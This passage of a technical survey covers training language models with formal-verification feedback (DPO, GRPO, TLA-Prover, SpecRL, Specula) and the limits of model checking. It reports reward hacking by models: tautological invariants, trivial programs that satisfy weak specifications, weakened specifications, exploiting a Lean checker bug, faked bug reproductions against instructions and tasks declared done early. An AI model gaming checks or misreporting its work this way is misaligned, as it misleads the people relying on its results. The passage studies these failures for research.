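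*RepV* (2025) describes a later method that selects training plans by a learned estimate of the probability that they comply with the rules. The method fine-tunes on plans that score above a threshold such as 0.9 and also builds preference pairs for DPO. The estimate can be wrong about a particular plan, so some training examples may break the rules.

### Learning from the failures

Fine-tuning on passing candidates ignores everything that failed. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) describes one way to make them: build a controller from each answer, check it against every specification, and prefer the answer that satisfies more of them. Four answers to one prompt give up to six pairs. For each pair, training reduces the loss

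> −log σ( β · [ log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here *w* is the preferred answer and *l* is the other. π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other.

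GRPO needs no pairs. The model writes *K* candidates for one prompt, and each receives a reward *r*, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The advantage of candidate *i* is

> *A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*K*</sub>)) / (std(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*K*</sub>) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. For a group of four, the advantages are as follows:

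| Verdicts | Mean reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 failures | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 passes, 2 failures | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 passes, 1 failure | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 failures | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 passes | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, but if all four candidates fail, every advantage is zero and the verdicts provide no training signal. Katz and Peled faced the same difficulty with genetic programming. It is worst on the tasks where the model most needs to improve.

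One response is to choose tasks of medium difficulty. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, trains on Lean theorems that the model proves in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts. Another is to drop every group whose rewards are all equal. Both avoid wasted computation, but neither helps the model solve a task it always fails.

Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO for a different reason. The Verus verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it can fail to prove a correct one. GRPO would then train the model to make that correct program less likely, whereas fine-tuning only on programs that pass verification would just leave it out of the training data.

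### TLA-Prover

Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, trained a language model with TLC's verdicts. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. Its task was to write a complete TLA+ module from an English description, including both the model of the system and the invariant for TLC to check. A program assigns each module to one of four tiers:

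| Tier | Result |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The TLA+ parser rejects the module |
| Silver | The module parses, but TLC finds a violation, cannot run it or runs out of time |
| Gold | TLC explores every reachable state and finds no violation |
| Diamond | The module reaches Gold, and TLC reports a violation after a small change to the invariant |

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 1,053 Diamond examples. Spencer and colleagues took the starting material from public TLA+ collections, and a trained generator wrote more modules.

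Two earlier GRPO recipes for the second stage were abandoned. In one, every answer ran into the length limit and earned the same minimum reward, so all the advantages were zero. In the version that worked, the model repairs a broken module from one of its earlier attempts. The reward is 0.1 for moving from Bronze to Silver, 0.3 from Silver to Gold and 0.6 from Gold to Diamond, and a repair that climbs several tiers earns the sum.

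Suppose the model makes four attempts to repair a Bronze module. Two stay at Bronze, one reaches Silver and one reaches Gold. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the advantages are −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and +1.68. If only Diamond counted, all four rewards would be zero and the group would have no effect on training. This still happens with graded rewards when no attempt improves the module.

This stage used only 42 broken modules, each with a fixed version, and took less than two hours on two graphics processors. Spencer and colleagues also trained a DPO version from the same fine-tuned model, with 343 pairs ranked by tier. They tested each version on 30 new problems, with one attempt at each:

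| Version | Parsed | Passed TLC (Gold) | Reached Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b before training | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 22 | 7 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning, then repair training | 24 | 9 | 9 |

The final model reached Diamond on 9 of the 30 problems (30%), and the DPO version on 6 (20%).

Spencer and colleagues describe this as about 3.5 times the untuned baseline of 8.6%. That baseline, from Bisharat and colleagues' study, is the average of 25 other language models on a different set of 26 problems. Some of those models may have been much weaker or stronger than gpt-oss-20b, and the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. It is fairer to compare gpt-oss-20b with itself before tuning, and on that comparison it went from 0 to 9.

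Even that result is imprecise, because with 9 successes in 30 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. DPO and repair training differ by three problems, too few to show which method is better. Spencer and colleagues also scored several intermediate versions on 30 held-out problems. If the final score came from the same 30, choosing between versions could have raised it slightly. On their project page, they call the numbers "an encouraging first step and not a final answer".

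The successes were mostly on small systems. The model solved two of three problems in each of mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, and none in communication, concurrency, transactions or puzzles. Most of its Diamond modules follow one template, with an invariant that just lists the values each variable may take. TLC's 60-second limit may encourage this, because a correct module with many states can run out of time and score no better than a wrong one.

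Repair training also did not teach the model to use counterexamples reliably. When Spencer and colleagues gave the final model TLC's error messages and three more tries, it solved no additional problems and repeated the same faulty structure each time.

### An invariant that is always true

A generator that writes its own invariant can pass TLC without describing anything useful. The simplest way is

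```
TypeOK == TRUE
```

Such an invariant is tautological: no state could make it false. The module reaches Gold even if the system it describes is badly broken. Since a tautological invariant works for every prompt, training a model only to pass TLC would reward it for writing them. PolySemist and GGMS avoid this problem because a person writes the properties and the search cannot change them.

The Diamond tier tests whether the invariant can fail. A program randomly alters the invariant by negating one of its parts, reversing a comparison or replacing a constant, and then runs TLC again. If an invariant requires a counter to stay between 0 and 2, changing the range to 1 to 2 produces a violation as soon as the counter is 0. According to Spencer and colleagues, if the invariant is just `TRUE`, TLC rejects none of the altered versions. Every module from the final model that reached Gold also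 reached Diamond. The DPO version produced one module that passed TLC but failed the Diamond test.

The test does not catch every tautology, however. The invariant `lock = lock` is always true, like `TRUE`, but reversing the comparison gives `lock # lock` ("lock is not equal to lock"), which is false in every state. TLC reports a violation, so the tautology reaches Diamond. Even `TRUE` would pass if the program negated it to `FALSE`.

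An invariant that can fail may still miss the property that matters. TLC accepts the unsafe lock from earlier, whose value always stays at 0, with the invariant `lock \in 0..2`, which requires the lock to be 0, 1 or 2. Changing the range to `1..2` causes a violation in the first state, so the module reaches Diamond even though both processes can be in their critical sections at once. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that non-trivial invariants can still miss the interesting behaviour. None of the four tiers compares the module with the English description either.

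### Weak specifications as a source of reward

Fixing the specification in advance does not solve the problem if the specification is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. A verified program earned a reward of 1, one that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, and any change to the specification earned nothing. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

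Tan then read the programs for five of these problems and found that some had earned the full reward without solving the task. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model wrote a program that called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

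Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and non-trivial. On these, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop does not measure how much of the earlier gain was exploitation, because the new tasks came from more sources and used a different answer format. Five problems are also too few for an estimate.

In a later run, a 30-billion-parameter model received the verifier's messages and could make up to four attempts. Its success rate rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. Training mostly improved the first attempts. Of 320 recorded held-out runs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only 3 succeeded after a failure.

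The risk of gaming the reward is greater when the model's task is to write the specification itself. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. When the models were rewarded only for compiling and verifying, the pass rate rose but the specifications became weaker, because the models left out conditions that were hard to prove.

Yan and colleagues added a reward for generating a specification at least as strong as a reference specification. The generated specification must accept every input the reference accepts, and its guarantees about the output must imply the reference's guarantees. On 300 programs assembled from several functions, the best model's first attempt passed verification 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

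A reference can be weak too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, instead reward a specification for ruling out wrong outputs. They run the program on sample inputs and alter the results. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, so a good specification should reject 3, 14 and 100. The reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains usable Dafny code;
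- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if it verifies;
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

Huang and colleagues give no reward to obviously empty specifications. Otherwise, the empty postcondition `ensures true` would receive 0.50 for verifying, while a serious specification that compiled but could not be proved would receive 0.20.

In one example, for a function that searches a list for a name, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Training against the reference produced a specification that rejected five, after which further improvement earned no more reward. With Huang and colleagues' reward, the specification rejected all eight. Both the check and the tests were necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verifying, the model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs but verified less often than before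 reinforcement learning. The method treats the existing program as correct, so if the program has a bug, the specification that best satisfies the reward describes the bug.

Empty specifications also get into training data. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in the Dafny2Verus dataset had tautological conditions, and that only 67 tasks remained after filtering. Wilf and colleagues started their training from 274 problems in a dataset of that name, so their results on the separate test set are more informative than the 65.6% they report on Dafny2Verus. They also call formal verification a "non-exploitable" training signal. This is true only if the specifications are sound, and their filter for invented specifications checks little more than whether they are well formed.

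### Exploiting a fault in the checker

A model can also earn a reward by triggering a bug in the checking software. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks each finished proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in the surrounding software let the `apply?` command report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug.

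The evidence is mixed on whether models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit of every accepted proof from three models. The audit used Lean to list the assumptions behind each theorem and looked for the one that marks a missing proof. Only the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had accepted proofs with this assumption, and only on one set of problems. The audit takes little compute, and a training system could run it before giving any reward.

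### What training adds to a search

Training can greatly reduce the number of checks a search needs. Raising the share of candidates that pass from 5% to 25% cuts the average number of checks needed to find one from 20 to 4. But the average can mislead, because training often helps most on tasks the model could already solve some of the time. TLA-Prover solved 11 of 30 problems (37%) with eight attempts at each. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 30% chance of success, it would have solved about 94%.

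Training also takes computing time. Each TLC run for TLA-Prover took between 1 and 60 seconds, and Tan's first experiment needed about 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier. Training may never save as much time as it takes if people use the generator to search for only one protocol, but it could if they use it for thousands of tasks.

A higher pass rate does not guarantee that any particular plan is safe. Even if 99% of a planner's outputs comply with the rules, the chance that at least one of 100 independent plans breaks them is about 63%. The model checker can find the bad plan before the robot runs it, but only if it checks every plan, including those from a model trained on its verdicts.

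## Who writes the specification, and does the checked model match the code?

A search can run TLC on every candidate and still return a bad program. The specification may omit something its author wanted, or the code that runs may behave differently from the model that TLC explored. TLC cannot detect either problem, because it only checks the model against the specification.

### Programs that do nothing

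With `Safe` as the only requirement, the lock sketch has more useless solutions than working ones:

| Candidates | Behaviour | `Safe` alone | `Safe` and a deadlock check | `Safe` and "some process eventually enters" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Both processes can be critical at once | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 108 | No process ever enters | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 36 | One process enters at a time | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

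The last column assumes weak fairness for each process's entry step.

Picking at random from the 144 candidates that satisfy `Safe` would return a useless lock three times out of four. An enumerator could do worse, because it tries short expressions first and `FALSE` is one of the shortest possible guards.

The deadlock check removes the 108 only because this model has no actions besides entering and exiting. If the model also had a clock that could always tick, some step would always be possible, so TLC would report no deadlock and all 108 would pass again. The liveness property would still reject them, because ticking does not let anyone in.

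Egolf and colleagues tested Scythe on protocols from collections for safety verification. Synthesis against safety properties alone often gave vacuous solutions, such as a guard filled with `FALSE`, so they added liveness properties to every protocol, along with any fairness assumptions these needed.

Other solutions were useless because they required a node to do something no real node can do. In two-phase commit, one hole determines how the set of yes votes changes when a node votes yes. The search could fill it with the empty set, which would erase the votes of other nodes. Egolf and colleagues replaced such sets with arrays that have one entry per node, and restricted the grammar so that an action could use only the appropriate entries.

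They also rewrote several protocols to separate the parts the search may change from the environment, which must stay fixed. Without that separation, a search could appear to make a protocol tolerate lost messages by changing the model so that the network never loses any.

### Detecting a vacuous pass

A property that looks demanding can hold only because the situation it covers never occurs. Suppose the lock's specification requires the lock to be nonzero whenever a process is in its critical section. All 108 do-nothing candidates satisfy this, because no process ever enters its critical section.

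Vacuity detection replaces part of a property with something harder to satisfy and runs the checker again. Here, `FALSE` could replace "the lock is not 0", so that the property forbids any process from ever being critical. If a candidate still passes, the condition on the lock made no difference and the original pass was vacuous. The 36 working locks fail the changed property, which shows that their original passes depended on the value of the lock.

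In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) looked for empty passes in TLA+ that language models wrote from English descriptions of 100 systems from public repositories. A fixed configuration file for each system names the properties that TLC must check, but the language model writes their definitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 300 modules in total, of which 30 passed. In nine of the 30, the system never left its starting state. Another nine checked only that variables had the right types. The remaining 12, or 4% of all modules, checked some aspect of the behaviour of a system that changed state.

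The researchers also tried a mutation test. They replaced each checked invariant with `TRUE` and counted the original pass as meaningful if TLC then reported a failure. Five modules met this standard, or 1.7%, the lowest success rate in the paper. But a vacuity test should make the property harder to satisfy, and this change makes it easier. No state violates `TRUE`, so the altered module can fail only if something else depends on the changed definition, as in the benchmark's 12-hour clock example, where the invariant also defines the starting states. The 1.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many passes were vacuous.

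The plain pass rate of 10% can also be too low, because 64% of the three models' failures were well-formed modules whose names did not match the configuration file. When the researchers put the names in the prompt and asked again, 18.7% of the new modules passed. That figure may include empty passes too.

### How well do language models write TLA+?

Published success rates vary widely. In their earlier study, Bisharat and colleagues tested 30 language models with 205 TLA+ specifications. The best-known results are that 26.6% of attempts parsed and 8.6% passed TLC. Both numbers are averages over the 25 open-weight models, some with only one or two billion parameters, and they come from two different styles of prompt.

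Individual models did much better on the 26 test problems. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote 23 modules that parsed, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote 14 that passed TLC. All 26 of GPT-5's modules parsed, and seven passed TLC. The study tested GPT-5 only with a prompt style on which every open-weight model scored zero on TLC, mostly because of the faults in the test setup described earlier, so the results do not show which model was better.

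The SysMoBench benchmark tests a harder skill, writing a TLA+ model of existing code. It covers eleven real systems, including Etcd's version of Raft and the leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed software. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (SIGOPS, 2026) reports the results of rerunning the benchmark with newer language models. The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Conformance measures how well the TLA+ model agrees with recorded runs of the code. The invariant scores ranged from 16% for the weakest language model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

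The gap between 26.6% and nearly 100% on syntax comes mostly from differences between the language models tested. SysMoBench's recent scores come from leading models of 2026, while Bisharat and colleagues' average includes small models that lower it. Leading models also made basic errors not long before. In SysMoBench's original results, as described in a review by Murat Demirbas (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often mixed Python into their TLA+, and DeepSeek-R1 used mathematical symbols in place of TLA+'s ASCII operators. SysMoBench also checks syntax one action at a time, so a module with a single bad action can still earn partial credit, while Bisharat and colleagues counted only modules that parsed as a whole.

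Cheng and colleagues have published newer scores as part of their work on Specula, the system of coding agents that writes TLA+ models of existing software. They applied SysMoBench's scoring to five other systems, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Agent | Syntax | Runs in TLC | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Code with standard TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
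| Specula | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary coding agent now scores far above the 46% average on conformance, although the systems were different. Specula's perfect scores are less surprising because it repairs its models with the same kind of check that the conformance score uses, and because the same team built Specula and SysMoBench.

People also did much of the difficult work before SysMoBench's tests began. Demirbas considers choosing what to leave out the hardest skill in TLA+, and the benchmark's instructions made that choice for the language models by listing which actions to include and which details to omit. The researchers supplied the invariants as templates, so the models only had to fit them to their own variable names.

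### When the model and the code differ

One of the 36 working locks lets a process enter only when the lock is 0 and then sets it to 1. TLC accepts it because `Enter` checks the lock and changes it in a single step. Ordinary code might read the lock first and write to it a moment later, which allows this run:

| Step | What happens | Process 1 | Process 2 | lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | idle | idle | 0 |
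| 1 | Process 1 reads 0 | idle | idle | 0 |
| 2 | Process 2 reads 0 | idle | idle | 0 |
| 3 | Process 1 writes 1 and enters | critical | idle | 1 |
| 4 | Process 2 writes 1 and enters | critical | critical | 1 |

The code violates `Safe` even though the model satisfies it, because the model leaves out something the code can do. When TLC finds that a model satisfies a safety property, that result applies to the code only if the model allows everything relevant that the code can do. If the model also allows behavior that the code doesn't, TLC can report bad runs that the code could never produce.

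A specification written by a language model can allow states the code never reaches or omit states it does reach. The SIGOPS article gives an example of each from Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election. In the real code, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of the other servers. Sonnet's model also kept the old votes, as is common in textbook protocols, so it reached states that ZooKeeper never does. When a real server receives a message from a later election round, it first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Sonnet's model refused such messages, so it left out states that the code reaches in every election.

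When the same researchers asked Claude to model Etcd's version of Raft, it produced a module very close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. In both cases, the language model followed a familiar template instead of the code. The module parsed and ran in TLC, so neither check revealed the problem.

Even short programs are difficult to model faithfully. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked eight older language models to translate 400 small Python programs into TLA+. Given three attempts at each program, the best language model produced a translation that ran in TLC for 66% of them. On average, no language model's translations contained more than about 50% of the correct states. When the researchers first rewrote each program as an explicit state machine, the average share across all eight rose from 34% to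 54%, although slightly fewer translations ran. This measure ignores extra states, so a translation that allows many states the program can't reach could still score 100%.

### Comparing the model with recorded runs

Trace validation tests conformance by checking whether a model can reproduce what the code did. Specula does this in three steps:

1. For each action in the TLA+ model, a coding agent identifies the matching place in the code and the variables to record there.
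2. The agent adds logging at those places and runs the software. The resulting trace lists each action with the state that followed.
3. TLC replays the trace in the model, one event at a time. At each event, the model must allow the recorded action and arrive at the recorded state. If it cannot, either the model or the logging is wrong, and the agent repairs it.

For the faulty lock, a trace of the run above would show process 2 entering while the lock is 1. The model forbids that, so the replay would fail and reveal the mismatch. But this works only if someone happens to record a run with that timing. In most runs, one process would finish writing before the other read the lock, and the trace would match the model.

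SysMoBench cuts each trace into single steps and tests them separately, which gives every action its own pass rate. In one run, an action for acquiring a particular kind of read lock had no steps to test because the code had never used that lock. A model may also keep only a summary of the real state, such as the length of a log and the term of its last entry. It then cannot reproduce an action that looks at an entry in the middle, and SysMoBench currently relaxes these checks by hand.

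Agents can also overfit a model to the traces. If the replay fails because a guard is too strict, the easiest repair is to remove the guard, and every trace will then pass. Trace validation cannot detect this because it tests only whether the model allows what the code did, not whether it allows things the code would never do.

Specula therefore also runs TLC on the repaired model. In a version of Raft from the Kudu database, an agent made the traces replay by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. TLC then found a run in which a delayed message erased an entry that the server had already committed. The correct repair was to remove entries only when they conflicted with the message. Running TLC catches an overfitted model only if the model violates one of the invariants.

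### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking found 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. One bug was a deadlock in GCC's library for parallel programs that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. It happens only when a thread finishes a task after all the others have started waiting.

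On the five systems in the table above, Specula found 62 bugs. Claude Code found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to more invariants, models that keep more of the relevant behaviour, and separate small models for risky situations. For example, one model might leave out crashes so that TLC can explore an unusual sequence of reads in more depth.

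Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because Specula reproduced every bug in the running software. A reproduction shows that the code behaves that way, but the developers still have to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

Specula had to repair its first model for all 48 systems, its invariants for 36 and its logging for 33. Of the violations it tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were false alarms that led it to correct the model or the invariants. A program search that used automatically written models and discarded every program that produced a violation could therefore throw away many good programs.

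Specula's results also depend heavily on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases Sonnet faked a reproduction by putting the running software into an illegal state, which the instructions forbade. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Specula found none and often declared the task done before finishing it. Cheng and colleagues saw no faked reproductions with Opus 4.8, but they give no formal guarantee that a model matches its code or that the invariants cover everything important.

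A full check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57. That is little compared with months of expert work, but far too much to repeat for thousands of candidates. A search would do better to explore designs in TLA+ and test conformance once, after someone has turned the chosen design into code. Conformance testing would also help when language-model agents carry out the design, since TraceFix's agents sometimes strayed from protocols that TLC had accepted. Tools such as Dafny and Verus avoid much of the mismatch between model and code because they verify the program itself.

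### Should people still write the specification?

Some TLA+ users think that automation removes the most useful part of the work. In *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again*, Andrew Helwer (2025) looks back on a job writing TLA+ for a company and concludes that computer scientists rely too much on tools and too little on thinking. Helwer mentions that Hillel Wayne, a TLA+ teacher, instead writes specifications together with a member of the client's team. Demirbas similarly worries that if language models tend to translate code line by line, and SysMoBench's conformance score rewards them for it, people may lose the insight that comes from deciding which details matter.

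Wayne objects to the quality of AI-written specifications. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) examines a project in which one action sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block" in the same step. The invariant requires `decision` to be "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. It could catch a forgotten update, but not an error caused by several processes acting in an unexpected order. Wayne sees this weakness in almost every specification that AI writes, and reports that Claude could not produce a good liveness property even with explicit instructions. Experts seem to get better results, which makes the tools less useful to the beginners who need the most help.

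On the other side, Cheng Huang of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, who had written TLA+ by hand for a decade, wrote that one AI-generated specification, which had revealed a real bug in Azure, "rivals human work". Wayne quoted him in the newsletter *Computer Things* (2025) and concluded at the time that language models greatly increase what a person can do with TLA+. In *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era*, A. Jesse Jiryu Davis (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that language models have mostly removed the difficulty of the syntax, but people still have to understand their system and define what "correct" means for it.

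Cheng and colleagues go further and automate both. Each specification they had earlier written by hand took months, which limited them to a few projects. Most of the 249 bugs Specula found might have gone unnoticed if each system had needed that much expert time. They also argue that agents can decide what to leave out of a model from its invariants. For example, one invariant of the concurrent hash map Papaya is that no entry may disappear. Specula therefore modelled the data that marks each slot as occupied but left out the hash function, because no invariant depends on it.

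The bugs Specula found show that AI-written invariants can now go well beyond the obvious ones Wayne describes, but liveness remains a weak point. Only 0.9% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties, and Specula mostly relies on TLC's deadlock check. In the original SysMoBench tests, the language models' TLA+ violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties, largely because fairness assumptions were missing or wrong. This weakness matters more in program search, which needs liveness properties to reject programs that do nothing.

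Specula also has information that a search for a new program lacks, because it infers what a system should do from existing code and what people have written about the system. For MongoDB, it worked out from the revision history that the developers had deliberately dropped one of Raft's guarantees to make writes faster. Checking an invariant copied from the Raft paper would have flagged that choice as a bug. Across all 48 systems, 87% of the invariants drew on code and comments, 74% on issue reports, code-change discussions or security advisories, and only 20% on documentation or published literature. A new protocol has no code or bug reports yet, so its requirements have to come mainly from the people who want it.

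## How far does a check of a small model reach?

Even when the specification is right and the model matches the code, TLC can only check a model small enough to explore completely. For a protocol as complicated as Raft, even four nodes can be too many. Each check therefore takes a lot of computation, and a protocol that passes may still fail with more nodes.

### State explosion

If each of *n* processes can be in any of *k* local states, the system has up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> combined states. With ten local states per process, three processes have up to 1,000 combined states, four have up to 10,000 and ten have up to 10 billion. A checker that explored 100,000 states per second would need about 28 hours to explore all 10 billion.

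Messages make the number of states grow much faster. Suppose each node has a separate channel to every other node, and a channel can hold up to three waiting messages of four kinds. One channel can hold 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 different message sequences, including the empty one. Three nodes have six channels, which gives 85⁶ combinations, or about 377 billion, before counting the nodes' own states. With four nodes and twelve channels, the number is about 10²³.

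These are upper limits, since TLC visits only the states that a run can reach. The seven-agent protocol that TraceFix repaired had 7.7 million such states. Adding a node or a message slot still tends to multiply the number of reachable states.

### What the checks cost a search

Scythe's results show how model size affects search time. Egolf and colleagues report that Scythe took 368 seconds to find a single missing guard in a large model of Raft reconfiguration. TLC used 359 of those seconds for 13 checks, or about 28 seconds per check. A similar task on a smaller Raft model also needed 13 checks, but each took only about 2 seconds.

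Scythe could spend 28 seconds on each check because its pruning constraints had removed almost all the other candidates. It generated 1,369 candidates in the larger task, and checking them all at that speed would have taken more than ten hours. Methods that learn from verdicts usually need far more checks. Tan's first training experiment called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times. At 28 seconds each, those calls would take 64 days on one machine, or about 15 hours on a hundred machines, since the checks within a batch of candidates do not depend on one another.

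Other parts of the search can take longer than checking. In one two-phase commit task, Scythe generated 493,492 candidates and checked 55, and TLC took 110 of the run's 2,654 seconds.

### Making checks cheaper

Symmetry reduction leaves fewer states to explore when processes are interchangeable. The working lock with `g` always 1 has three reachable states: nobody is inside, process 1 is inside, or process 2 is inside. The last two differ only in the processes' names, so a checker looking for a violation of `Safe` needs to explore only one of them. With *n* interchangeable processes, this reduces the number of states by up to a factor of *n*!, which is 6 for three processes and 24 for four. However, symmetry reduction can hide liveness errors, because once the two states are merged, a loop in which only process 1 keeps entering looks the same as one in which the processes take turns.

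Bounded symbolic checking with Apalache avoids listing states, which helps when a few steps can lead to a huge number of them. But a pass covers only runs up to the chosen length. With a limit of one step, Apalache would accept the lock that lets both processes in, because the violation takes two steps. Solving the constraints can also be slow.

Caching saves work when the generator repeats itself, as Qwen did in more than half of its answers to the TLA+ tasks. The search can store each verdict and reuse it for any candidate with the same text or the same simplified form.

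Running fast checks first also saves time. A parser can reject malformed text almost instantly, stored counterexamples can eliminate many of the remaining candidates, and a two-node instance can catch others before TLC tries three or four nodes. If a 2-second check rejects 95% of candidates and the rest need a further 28 seconds, the average time per candidate is 2 + 0.05 × 28 = 3.4 seconds, compared with 28 if every candidate went straight to the larger check. A failure on the small instance is enough to reject a candidate if the protocol has to work at that size.

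### When a check runs out of time

A check that times out is inconclusive. For example, if TLC has explored every state within ten steps of the start, it has ruled out violations only within those ten steps. Accepting the candidate could let an unsafe program through, but rejecting it could lose a correct one. The search also cannot derive a pruning constraint, because there is no counterexample.

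Treating timeouts as failures also favours programs that do very little. A lock that never lets any process in has one reachable state, so TLC finishes immediately, while a useful protocol may have millions. TLA-Prover's 60-second limit may have had this effect.

A search loop should therefore record a timeout as a third result, "unknown". It can retry the candidate later with more time, a smaller instance or a symbolic checker. It should return a candidate as a solution only after a check finishes, and it should not report that a sketch has no solution while any candidates remain unknown. Scythe avoided the problem by setting no time limit on individual TLC checks. Every verdict was complete, but a single slow check could use up the time for the whole search.

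### Correct for three nodes, wrong for four

In a task with two missing guards in the large Raft model, Scythe's first solution was correct for up to three nodes but wrong for four or more. The same thing happened with two missing guards in the smaller Raft model. Egolf and colleagues write that the failures surprised them.

This kind of error can arise with a simple voting rule that lets any two nodes approve a decision. With three nodes, any two pairs share a member, and that member can refuse to approve conflicting decisions. With four nodes, nodes 1 and 2 can approve one decision while nodes 3 and 4 approve a conflicting one. Even an exhaustive check with three nodes cannot reveal this fault.

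Egolf and colleagues responded by adding an option to check each candidate on a larger instance just before returning it. If the candidate fails, the search continues. With this option, Scythe solved the smaller task correctly in 750 seconds, including the extra checks. It also reached a correct candidate in the larger task, but the check with four nodes had run for about two hours without finishing when the search reached its four-hour limit.

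Checking a protocol with four nodes does not show that it is correct with five, so Egolf and colleagues used the proof system TLAPS to prove the main safety property for any number of nodes. They proved it for every protocol in their main results except Peterson's algorithm, which always has two processes. The proofs did not cover liveness, so the evidence that these protocols make progress still comes from checking finite instances.

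Most of Scythe's first solutions worked at every size. One reason is that a grammar can refer to the set of all nodes but not to a particular node, so a candidate cannot contain a special case for node 3. GGMS's learned transition tables lack this advantage because each is for a fixed number of processes.

### Proving a protocol for every size

The usual way to prove a safety property for every size is to find an inductive invariant. This is a condition `Inv` that meets three requirements:

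- every initial state satisfies `Inv`;
- if a state satisfies `Inv`, so does every state that one step can reach from it;
- every state that satisfies `Inv` also satisfies the safety property.

The first two requirements mean that every run, however long, stays within the states allowed by `Inv`. The third means that all those states are safe, so there is no need to list the reachable states.

`Safe` itself is not inductive for the working lock. Consider a state in which process 1 is critical, process 2 is idle and the lock is 0. `Safe` holds there, but process 2 can enter in the next step and break it. The lock can never reach this state, but `Safe` alone does not exclude it. A stronger condition does:

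```
Inv  ==  /\ \A i, j \in P : (mode[i] = "critical" /\ mode[j] = "critical") => i = j
         /\ \A i \in P : mode[i] = "critical" => lock = 1
```

Here `P` is the set of processes, `\A` means "for all" and `=>` means "implies". The first line means that at most one process is critical, and the second means that the lock is 1 whenever a process is critical.

At the start, no process is critical, so `Inv` holds. A process can enter only when the lock is 0. By the second line, no process is critical at that point, so the entering process is alone, and it sets the lock to 1. When a process exits, the lock returns to 0, and by the first line no other process is critical. This argument does not depend on the number of processes, so it proves the lock safe for any number of them.

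### How IC3Syn finds an inductive invariant

Finding the extra conditions is hard for a real protocol. Cao and colleagues, whose attempt to get a whole invariant from Claude Opus 4.6 failed 44 times, built a tool called IC3Syn (May 2026) to divide up the work. It follows IC3, an established method that builds an invariant from smaller conditions called clauses. IC3 keeps a series of "frames". The first contains the initial states, and each later frame is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach within a certain number of steps. Cao and colleagues describe the following loop:

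1. Apalache looks for a bad state in the newest frame, meaning one from which a single step would break the safety property.
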